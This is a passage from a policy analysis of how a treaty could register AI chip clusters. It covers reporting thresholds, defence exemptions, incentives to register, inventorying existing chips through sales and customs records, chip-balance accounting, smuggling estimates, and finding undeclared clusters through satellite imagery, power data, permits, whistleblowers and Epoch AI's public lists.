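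A hall of 600 H100s is above some of these thresholds and below others. It draws about 720 kW, so in the EU its operator has to report it. Its capacity is 9.5 million TPP, so a Chinese company could rent all of it without crossing the threshold in the US remote-access rule. The 2023 plan would not have covered it, but it is almost 40 times the size at which the MIRI draft would require registration.

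Even US law applies more than one test to the same data hall. Holland & Knight quotes BIS's view that an older rule already required a licence if a company from a listed country was the main remote user, with more than half the computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable. On BIS's reading, a Chinese customer that rented 520 of 1,000 H100s would count as the main user, even though its 8.2 million TPP would be well below the new threshold. An operator therefore needs to know each tenant's share of the computing power as well as the number of chips.

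The EU database treats each data centre separately, while the US rule adds up sites linked so closely that they share resources and work as one. Morrison Foerster therefore suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the capacity that serves customers from the listed countries. A threshold can thus lead operators to rearrange the capacity it is meant to measure. The US rule can also miss a customer that splits its rentals among unconnected providers, each below the limit.

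The hardest cases involve several countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, spent more than $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years, The Tech Portal reports. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy about 120,000 chips. US officials have been criticised for not acting on suspicions that some of the chips went to China, which Megaspeed denies. Singapore has jurisdiction over the company, Malaysia over the data centres and the United States over Nvidia's sales records, so none of the three governments can obtain all the evidence under its own law.

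A Chinese tenant would add a fourth country, and states could then count the same chips several times or not at all, just as companies can. The country where the chips are located should register them, because it can send an inspector and cut off the power. The owner's and tenant's countries should file matching reports with the same chip identifiers. The register would not add these reports to the total.

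A common unit would be easier to agree on than a common threshold. States can keep their own thresholds if every report gives the model and number of chips, because anyone can then calculate TPP, H100-equivalents or approximate power use. No one can work out which chips a data hall contains from a power figure alone.

### Exemptions for defence sites

Most of these schemes leave out defence sites. The EU directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection, and China's platform covers capacity offered to the public. Governments have good reason for this, since an enemy could use the address of a military data centre to attack it. But a complete exemption means that the register omits an unknown amount of computing capacity.

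Suppose a state has bought 500,000 H100-equivalents, registers 440,000, and says the other 60,000 are in exempt defence sites. Nobody outside the government can tell whether that is true, or whether only 20,000 went to the armed forces and 40,000 went to a hidden cluster like D. Civilian companies could also use the exemption if it depends on what a site is used for, because a government could take a commercial cluster off the register by signing a defence contract for the whole building.

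A military exemption would work better if it covered details rather than whole sites. The state would report how many chips of each type its armed forces hold but leave out the addresses and tenants. It could also accept a limit on that number, so that an expansion of military computing would at least require an explanation. Rival states would still need some way to check each other's figures, and they may refuse to allow even that. But a reported total would let inspectors calculate the largest cluster the exemption could conceal.

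### Incentives to register and the market in unregistered chips

Even reading every label by hand costs an honest operator little compared with the hardware, which might be worth $300 million for 10,000 chips. Operators are more likely to worry about revealing customers to competitors or admitting a past offence. An owner who expects a fine for coming forward may wait. BIS encourages companies that may have broken its older rule on remote users to disclose this voluntarily, and Katten recommends that they speak to a lawyer first.

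The most promising incentive is a benefit that operators can get only by registering. The US reporting exemption works this way, since American companies don't need a licence as long as the monthly reports are filed. Chipmakers could likewise reserve repairs, warranties and software updates for registered chips, and lenders could accept only registered chips as collateral. Such benefits matter to a company that plans to use its chips for years and then sell them, but they would do little to persuade a state that can maintain its own hardware.

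Critics of registration can reply that it makes unregistered chips more valuable to anyone with something to hide. Suppose an ordinary H100 costs $30,000 and a secretive buyer will pay $45,000 for one without a record, so the seller gains $15,000. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the fine must exceed $150,000 per chip for the seller to lose money on average. If the chance is 50%, a fine just over $30,000 is enough. Severe penalties are therefore a poor substitute for finding the chips. Rewards for informants could raise the chance of catching sellers. Under the Senate's bill, informants would receive between $15 million and $45 million from a fine of $150 million for 1,000 chips.

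Export bans have already created a black market in chips. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 a chip, $800 million would buy nearly 27,000 chips. A register would make some of this trade harder, because an owner who secretly sold a registered chip would later have to explain why it was missing. The supply would therefore come mainly from chips that had never been registered. The premium for these chips would be highest in the first years, when many old chips were still unrecorded. A register that began with only new chips would not reduce that supply.

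Buyers can also avoid registration by choosing other suppliers. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, objects that US tracking rules would push customers towards foreign chips. This is a serious problem for a register that depends on US export law, because every customer who switched to Huawei would disappear from American records. How many would switch depends on whether they could buy enough comparable chips elsewhere and how much the tracking bothered them. The objection is much weaker if the country where a data centre stands requires the same report for every brand, because an operator who changed supplier would still have to report.

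## Making the first inventory of existing chips

A law requiring factories to register every new chip before it ships would not cover the chips already in use. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Whoever compiles a first inventory has to trace that hardware through records that companies and governments kept for other reasons, such as tax, warranties and customs duty.

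Scher and Thiergart would locate existing chips once, through owners' reports and inspections, and then monitor them so that nobody has to search for them again. This makes the first count very important. If it misses a chip, the owner can later move that chip anywhere without causing a discrepancy, because the register has no entry for it.

### Five kinds of record

| Record | What it proves | Where the trail ends |
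|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Someone admits to having the chips | At anyone who stays silent |
| Maker's sales ledger | A chip left the maker on a certain date for a named buyer | At the first buyer, often a server builder |
| Server builder's or distributor's records | Which chips went into which server, and who ordered it | At the first resale |
| Customs entry | Goods of a certain class and value crossed a border | At the port of entry, which may be a transit hub |
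| Payment | Money passed between two parties | At the bank account, with no sign of where the chips are |

Mandatory declarations come first because they are quick, and Scher and colleagues treat them as the foundation of the inventory. But if an owner has 1,000 chips and declares 900, the declaration won't reveal the other 100. Governments could encourage honesty by buying chips, or by letting owners keep them in a monitored hall with cheap electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. In the invented distribution used earlier to compare thresholds, clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents held 600,000 in total. Buying them all at $30,000 each would cost $18 billion, so most governments would probably prefer to offer hosting.

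Chip makers' sales ledgers show what a declaration should contain. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these ledgers from large makers such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and from start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq. Outsiders have to estimate most sales figures because, as Epoch AI notes, companies do not disclose exact sales for most chips and periods. A government with legal power could demand the ledgers, with a serial number on each line. Even a company that designs its own chips usually leaves a record with a supplier. Google's TPUs, for example, come through the chip company Broadcom, which shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

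Nvidia's top five customers provide a little over half of its data-centre revenue, so its sales records for a few buyers cover a large part of the existing chips. Many of its other customers buy through companies that build servers, such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. For those chips, the inventory also needs the builders' records, which can match a chip's serial number to a server's serial number and a delivery address.

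A front company can break this link without falsifying any entry. US prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a company that passed many of them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China and that the allegations have not been proven in court. The records showed a real sale to a real buyer, but according to the indictment, the buyer had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Inventory staff could look for similar mismatches by comparing each buyer's purchases with its electricity supply, much as Malaysia could do for the whole country.

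Installation and repair visits can add another record. One $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the customer had installed the equipment properly. Yet the broker who arranged that order is in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases, with 2,400 chips. A visit proves little beyond where the chips were that day.

For an international inventory, Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of sales data instead of reading every record. They expect even a secret government project to have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. That is likely for a state that depends on imports, but less likely for one that can make its own chips.

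Customs data are better for estimating national totals than for finding clusters. Epoch AI combines them with domestic production figures and estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. According to World Trade Atlas, a trade statistics website, the trade codes cover all chips, computers and parts, not just AI chips. The recorded destination also may not be the final one. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* shows Hong Kong as the largest importer of processors in 2023, but traders there re-export many goods.

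Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal a gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 chips at $40,000 each. The pattern is consistent with smuggling, as Epoch AI says, but it could also arise because the two customs offices classify the same server differently, or because one records where a machine was built and the other where it was loaded. The figures also don't identify a buyer.

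A bank transfer may lead from a shell company to whoever financed it, but payments are poor evidence of how many chips changed hands. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for a site in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI calculates that this many chips would cost about $20 billion at the usual price of under $50,000 per GPU, including networking. It suggests that the larger sum may include a later expansion or other equipment. Dividing the $40 billion by the usual price would give about 800,000 chips, twice the reported number.

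Prices also vary by buyer. The largest cloud companies pay around 5% to 10% less than others, so they get 3% to 6% more chips for their money than the average price implies. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A payment of $60 million could therefore buy 2,000 chips at $30,000 each, or 1,000 on the black market at twice that price.

### The deadlines in the MIRI draft

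The main text of the MIRI draft gives states 120 days to register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but a table in its appendix sets deadlines by cluster size and allows longer for the smallest (in the row "Days to register clusters"). The table also rates the methods a state can use to search its own territory.

| H100-equivalents | Deadline in the appendix | Methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|
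| 100,000 | Day 1 | Declarations, sales records, inspections, satellite images, interviews |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | Declarations, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | Day 100 | Declarations, inspections, interviews, storage and compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 16 | Year 2 | Declarations, storage and compensation, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
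| 1 | Never | None |

The notes after the table reduce the conflict. Under the notes, owners should report all covered clusters to their own authorities by day 100, and the authorities share the information internationally. The authorities then spend two years tracking clusters of between 16 and 100. On this reading, a state could file its register on time using what owners had declared, then use the two years to find anything the owners had left out.

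But besides the declarations, the main text requires each state to locate every covered cluster and bring it into a declared facility within the same 120 days. A state that followed the appendix but had not yet found its smaller clusters would be in breach from day 121. The staged alternative described earlier would follow a third schedule, with 10 days for data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 for those above 10,000, whereas both are expected on day 1 under the appendix.

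The appendix is more realistic about small clusters. In its invented distribution, 25,000 clusters exceed the threshold of 16. Authorities would have to find 800 between day 1 and day 10, or about 89 a day, and another 4,000 by day 100, or 44 a day. Finding the remaining 20,000 by the end of the two years would then take 32 a day, while finding them by day 120 would take 1,000 a day.

Scher and colleagues assume that states have already been tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect, so the work for day 1 starts earlier. On day 1, officials go to the largest sites to stop anyone from removing chips. In the invented distribution, the clusters due on day 1 hold 74% of the registered capacity. That share rises to 88% by day 10 and 96% by day 100.

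The draft would be clearer if it set one deadline for owners to declare clusters of every size, and later deadlines, depending on cluster size, for inspectors to confirm them. Each entry could then show whether the cluster had been inspected or only declared.

If an operator moves chips between visits, inspectors may count them twice or miss them altogether. Suppose inspectors visit site X on day 10 and site Y on day 50. If the operator moves 2,000 chips from Y to X on day 30, inspectors see them at neither site. The draft requires 14 days' notice and official approval for each transfer, which would help. Every declaration should also list chips as of the same reference date, with later moves listed separately.

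### The chip balance

Once the declarations are in, staff can compare them with what the makers shipped. The chip balance starts with the total shipped and subtracts the chips that are registered, in stock, in transit or destroyed, which leaves the chips that are unaccounted for.

Nuclear inspectors use the same method, which they call material balance accounting. They take a plant's opening stock of uranium or plutonium, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because scales and samples are imprecise and some material stays behind in pipes, so inspectors compare it with the error they expect from their measurements.

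The following figures are invented.

| Item | Chips |
|---|---|
| Shipped by makers | 10,000,000 |
| Registered | 9,400,000 |
| In stock or in transit | 300,000 |
| Destroyed | 150,000 |
| Unexplained | 150,000 |

If the unexplained chips are H100s, they are enough for 9,375 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that does not have to be registered under the MIRI draft. They could also fill nearly four clusters the size of the undeclared cluster D.

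These chips may not exist, because every total in the table has some error. The standard error is the usual measure of that error's likely size. If the standard error of the whole balance is 1% of shipments, or 100,000 chips, the remainder of 150,000 is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. Even if nobody had hidden any chips, errors of that size would produce a remainder of 150,000 or more about 7% of the time. The true number of missing chips could also be as high as 350,000. If shipments and registrations each have an independent error of 1%, the combined standard error is about 137,000, and the remainder is only 1.1 standard errors from zero.

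| Standard error of the balance | In chips | Size of the 150,000 remainder in standard errors | Remainder needed to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1.5 | 200,000 |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 3 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 15 | 20,000 |

For a single cluster of 40,000 chips to stand out by two standard errors, the balance would have to be accurate to 0.2%.

Staff can use a better method for chips than for plutonium because each chip has its own identifier. If makers supply the identifiers of all 10 million chips, staff can cross off the 9.4 million that match an entry in the register. That leaves 600,000 specific chips, and staff can question the first buyer of each. A mistyped identifier would also be fairly easy to recognise, because it would leave one chip on the makers' list with no match in the register and one register entry with an identifier that no maker had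 issued.

Where identifiers are lacking, it helps to draw up a separate balance for each buyer. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs up to November 2025. Nvidia found the equivalent of some 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving a gap of about 50,000. In a world total of 10 million with a standard error of 1%, that gap would go unnoticed because it is only half the standard error. In Megaspeed's own balance, a 1% error is 1,360 chips, and the gap is more than 36 times that. The gap is far too large to be a rounding error, but it does not prove diversion, which Megaspeed denies.

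The smaller items in the balance are often the least certain. A balance that starts with shipments must not subtract the maker's unsold stock, since those chips were never in the total. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, which would have been 525,000 chips if it had all been finished chips at $40,000 each. Subtracting them by mistake would have hidden a real gap, because the error would have been several times the gap's size.

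The number of chips that have left the maker but are not yet running changes over time, as does the delay before they enter service. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave took about three months to put new chips into service in early 2025 and about five weeks by the end of the year. Five makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. At that rate, a one-week error in the estimated average delay changes the estimate of chips not yet running by nearly 350,000 H100-equivalents.

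There may be no evidence that a chip was destroyed. The MIRI draft would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, but nobody issued such certificates for chips scrapped years ago. Epoch AI had to assume that CoreWeave retired about half of its 17,000 older GPUs in 2023. If the owners in the worked example could not document any of the 150,000 destroyed chips, the unexplained remainder would double to 300,000.

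Duplicate entries can also offset missing ones. If operators registered 100,000 chips twice, the register would contain only 9.3 million different chips, and the true remainder would be 250,000. A small remainder is therefore reassuring only after staff have removed the duplicates.

### How many AI chips there are, and who has them

Public estimates give a rough idea of the total to expect from the inventory. One is the figure of more than 15 million. Another follows from Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were roughly 3% of the world stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Because the 3% is rounded, that total could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million.

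Nvidia is by far the largest maker. The graphic from Voronoi gives these shipments for the last quarter of 2025.

| Maker | H100-equivalents shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25% of all AI computing capacity sold since 2022, with about three quarters of that share coming from its own TPUs. Complete declarations from the five companies would therefore cover most of the world's capacity.

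| Owner | Estimate for the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, including chips awaiting installation | 852,000 | 811,000 to 866,000 |
| xAI | 550,000 | Not given |
| Chinese customers, Nvidia chips bought officially | 400,000 | Not given |
| Chinese customers, smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a missing range means only that the figure has no statistical model behind it, not that the figure is certain.

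Chips owned outside the big companies are difficult to inventory. About a quarter of the computing capacity of Nvidia's chips, probably around 4 million H100-equivalents, belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown. These owners include dozens of neoclouds and many of the "sovereign AI" projects. The totals also omit the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though Epoch AI says these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's. For China, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on computing clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the country discloses little.

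These estimates are too imprecise for a useful balance. CoreWeave publishes more about its chips than most owners, yet the 90% range for its holdings is about 6% wide, or roughly 3% either way. A 3% error in a world total of 22 million H100-equivalents is 660,000, as many as the central estimate of all smuggled chips. Adding up the holdings of many owners does not necessarily reduce the error, because if Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has probably overestimated the holdings of most of Nvidia's customers too.

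The same chips can convert to different numbers of H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI uses their 8-bit speed where they have one, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed. Staff should therefore draw up the balance separately for each chip model and convert the result to H100-equivalents only at the end.

The stock is also growing fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025 equaled 4.5 million H100s. If that pace continued, the first nine months of 2026 added about 22 million H100-equivalents, as much as all previous years together. Each year that passes before factories start registering new chips makes the first inventory much larger.

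### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI used two methods to reach its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. One starts with indictments and press reports from 2024 and 2025, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted from legal channels or missing. Epoch AI lowers this number to account for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that about 25% of smuggled chips have been detected, but allows for 10% to 80%. This method gives 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

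The second route starts from the Chinese market and multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers each handled 204 to 12,000 chips. This route gives about 700,000 for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Combining the two routes gives a final range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The two results are close, but some cases appear in both. The assumed detection rate, which matters most for the first route, draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than either.

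Other estimates overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. For all of 2024, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This overlap is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adopted part of the CNAS method.

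Chip makers have already recorded smuggled chips as sales to a first buyer who appeared legitimate. A chip balance counts these chips as unexplained until their current holders declare them. Epoch AI's estimated range for smuggled chips is 1.3% to 7.3% of a world stock of 22 million. In the worked example of 10 million chips, the same percentages would give 130,000 to 730,000 smuggled chips, so smuggling alone could explain the whole remainder of 150,000.

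Subtracting an estimate of smuggling from the balance would still be a mistake. At the central estimate of 3%, staff would subtract 300,000 chips from a balance of 150,000 and conclude that nothing was missing. But someone could be training a model on the smuggled chips. A state could also hide chips it had bought legally and let others assume that they had been smuggled.

The only sound way to remove smuggled chips from the remainder is to register them, so their holders need a reason to come forward. Epoch AI notes that selling these chips is not illegal within China, so holders there may have little to fear from their own government and may worry more about exposing their suppliers abroad. A treaty could offer an amnesty that lets them declare chips without saying where they got them, but the United States would have to accept that some smugglers would go unpunished. Chip makers could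 still use genuine serial numbers to look up the first buyer, so the amnesty would have to cover that company too.

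## Finding clusters that nobody has declared

Some owners will stay silent even if an amnesty would protect them. Inspectors can use a chip balance to estimate how many chips are missing, but not where they are. To find them, inspectors need evidence that the owners don't control, such as images of buildings, electricity use, official paperwork and reports from people who worked at the sites. Most of this evidence is weaker for smaller clusters.

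### Images of buildings

Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes large AI data centres from warehouses and factories in satellite images by the combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear land and put on roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, and so estimate how much heat it removes, analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

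*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that these signs fade as clusters get smaller. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 m², but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building that size. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

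Their main evidence is an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 MW). Four misses are too few to set a firm lower limit on the size that can be detected, and some large sites may escape notice too. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside yet can hold tens of thousands of chips, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

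Heat is harder to hide than fans, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes infrared images as particularly promising. But it lists ways to avoid detection, such as building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would release 150 to 200 MW of heat, yet they think infrared images would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to notice. A 150 MW cluster would take 625 capsules like the 240 kW one Microsoft tested off Orkney. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar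 pressure-proof hulls, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships, which normally broadcast their positions, can lay the power cables.

Repairs would be an even bigger problem under water. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians could not reach the hardware. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose an underground site or one disguised as a factory. Technicians can work normally at both, so this conclusion does little to help inspectors.

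### Power, permits and purchases

A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 120 MW, at 1.2 kW each. Few sites use that much, and Scher and colleagues suggest visiting those that do, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. They add that a state could bury the power lines, but that the digging would take a long time and satellites could photograph it.

A state can also avoid the public grid. Wasil and colleagues mention placing the data centre inside a power plant. Scher and Thiergart point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs hardly any disguise, because it draws 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes. A cluster of 100 H100s uses about as much as a mid-sized commercial customer, of which there are millions.

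Permits are more useful for finding companies' clusters than states' secret ones, because a government that wants to hide a site can keep its permits secret. In the United States, a data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, and many local authorities publish the applications. These list the number and capacity of the generators, and often the address, the owner and the number of planned buildings. Generator capacity is only a rough guide to the size of the cluster, because some of the largest sites have much less backup power than they need at full load.

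Purchases can reveal an undeclared cluster even when permits don't. Wasil and colleagues propose looking for imports of chips or other important parts that exceed what a region's declared sites need, and having banks report unusual payments for AI hardware. A buyer can try to avoid these checks by using shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips. Cooling equipment and transformers may then be better clues than the chips, because smugglers have less reason to disguise an order for ordinary chillers. Inspectors could ask why a company with no known data centre is buying 100 MW of cooling.

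### Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence

The people who work in a building know what it contains, even when it looks ordinary from outside. Interviewers can question cooling engineers, equipment sellers and AI researchers about sites missing from the register. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so interviewing a large share of them is realistic.

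Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how effective they are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. The table shows how much both matter, assuming each person decides independently.

| People who know about the cluster | Chance of a report within a year if each has a 1% chance of reporting | If each has a 0.1% chance |
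|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

To make each person more likely to report, the MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports, ban retaliation, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would not pay them. Scher and colleagues mention payment as an option, but note that some may see it as bribing citizens to betray their country. Payment has worked in finance. The bank Merrill Lynch agreed to a $415 million settlement with US regulators in 2016, and the three people who had reported the bank later received a total of $83 million, a fifth of the settlement.

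A state may watch its staff so closely that none of them can contact an inspector. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, so that meeting inspectors does not by itself mark someone as an informant. A state could still keep the staff of a secret project off the interview list.

Intelligence agencies can work without the other state's consent, by recruiting agents or intercepting messages. The IAEA sought a special inspection in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. Under the MIRI draft, states would pass what they know to a central office, and the United States and China would each run their own verification effort with access to everything that office receives. However, Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence hard to verify. Showing the evidence may expose its source, so an agency may have to ask a rival's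 allies to take its word.

### The smallest cluster that a search can reveal

Scher and colleagues give a rough judgement for each size of cluster. The table lists these judgements alongside the power each size of cluster would use and the visible signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe.

| H100-equivalents | Power at 1.2 kW each | Visible signs | Judgement in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
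| 100,000 | 120 MW | Very large site, substation, power lines | Easy to find |
| 10,000 | 12 MW | Cooling too large for the building | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | Unclear |
| 100 | 120 kW | Ordinary air conditioning | Quite difficult below this size |

The draft's ratings of each method follow the same pattern. For one state checking another, Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and power data as very useful for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. At 1,000 chips, they rate images as somewhat useful and do not rate power data. They rate whistleblowers as very useful at every size down to 16 chips, which seems too hopeful, since three or four people could run a cluster that small.

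Two MIRI papers with the same lead author differ on how likely a search is to find undeclared clusters. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that a state could probably hide each of several clusters of 5,000 chips, including their cooling, so they preferred to track chips from the factory. The 2025 draft rates a search as more likely to succeed for clusters of 10,000 chips. The two sizes are close, and the papers partly describe different situations. The draft mainly discusses clusters that already exist when a treaty begins, most of which companies built without trying to hide them. The 2024 paper assumes a state that plans to cheat from the start.

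Koopmanschap and Barten expect searchers to find most clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody deliberately conceals them. But they say nobody can rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Cluster D, the undeclared cluster of 40,000 chips in the first section, is within that range. It would use about 48 MW, so searchers would probably find it in an ordinary building but might miss it in a tunnel with its own power supply.

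Baker and colleagues rely on images even less. Of their six layers of verification, three use technology in or near the chips and three use people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. They use satellite images and public information only as supplements. This fits the paper's scope of thousands of chips, because buildings that hold so few begin to look ordinary.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but it involves a trade-off between missed sites and false alarms. Suppose a country has 2,000 buildings that could hold 10,000 chips, and one of them does. A search of satellite images has an 80% chance of flagging that building but also flags 5% of the others, or about 100. A search of power data is equally accurate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the image search. If inspectors pursue only buildings that both searches flag, they can expect about 5 false alarms but have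 only a 64% chance of catching the real site. If they pursue every building that either search flags, that chance rises to 96%, but they can expect about 195 false alarms.

These figures hold only if the methods' mistakes are unrelated. An underground hall could be hidden from both visible and infrared imaging, so using both may add little to the chance of finding it, whereas an informant inside the hall would add much more.

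A register therefore can't rely mainly on searches if clusters of a few thousand chips matter. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls, even if new chips are tracked from the factory.

### Epoch AI's public lists

The nearest public equivalent of a worldwide register comes from Epoch AI, which keeps two lists. The older one covers GPU clusters, or AI supercomputers, and relies mainly on company announcements and media reports, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The newer one covers frontier data centres and also uses satellite images and permits to check what companies have built. It started with 13 sites in the United States and by late November 2026 had 96 in several countries, with 15.1 GW of power for their computers. The largest by computing capacity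 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

The search usually begins with a lead from the news, another database, social media or the older list. For example, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi, staff looked at images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Staff sometimes find other sites while searching, as when they were looking for a Meta data centre and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

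After locating a site, Epoch AI estimates its power from the number and type of cooling units. It then estimates the number of chips by dividing that figure by the power each chip needs, and checks the result against other evidence where it can. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and staff chose 147. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With an error of that size, a site estimated to have 100,000 chips could have anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000, even if staff had identified the chip model correctly.

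On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The missing share could therefore be 21% to 70%. Most of it is probably not secret. The list concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and the many sites below 100 MW may together hold a lot of capacity. An earlier edition that Koopmanschap and Barten used covered only 15% of chips, so much of what was missing then had just not been researched yet.

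The entries also have gaps. Epoch AI names an owner for 86 of the 96 sites, at least one user for 71 and a street address for 82. It labels each chip count as disclosed or estimated, and each identification of an owner as confident, likely or speculative.

Epoch AI's model at first gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. That was far too much for a building of that size, so the error was large enough to notice. A similar mistake at a less familiar site might have produced a believable number. The method also depends on leads, so a site that nobody has mentioned publicly is unlikely to get onto the list unless it is near one that staff are studying.

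### Estimating how many sites are missing from two lists

If two teams compile lists separately, the overlap between them can indicate how many sites both have missed. Ecologists use this method to count animals. For example, they mark and release some of the fish in a lake, then catch more later and see how many have marks.

Suppose list A has 400 sites, list B has 300, and 240 are on both. List A then includes 80% of B's sites. If it also includes 80% of all sites, the total is 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500. The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different sites, which leaves about 40 that nobody has found. Chance alone makes the estimate of 500 uncertain by about 18 either way, so the number missing could be anywhere from 22 to 58.

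The calculation assumes that a site on list B is no more likely than any other site to be on list A. But large sites are easier to find, so they are more likely to be on both lists. The next table uses invented numbers to divide the same 460 sites by size.

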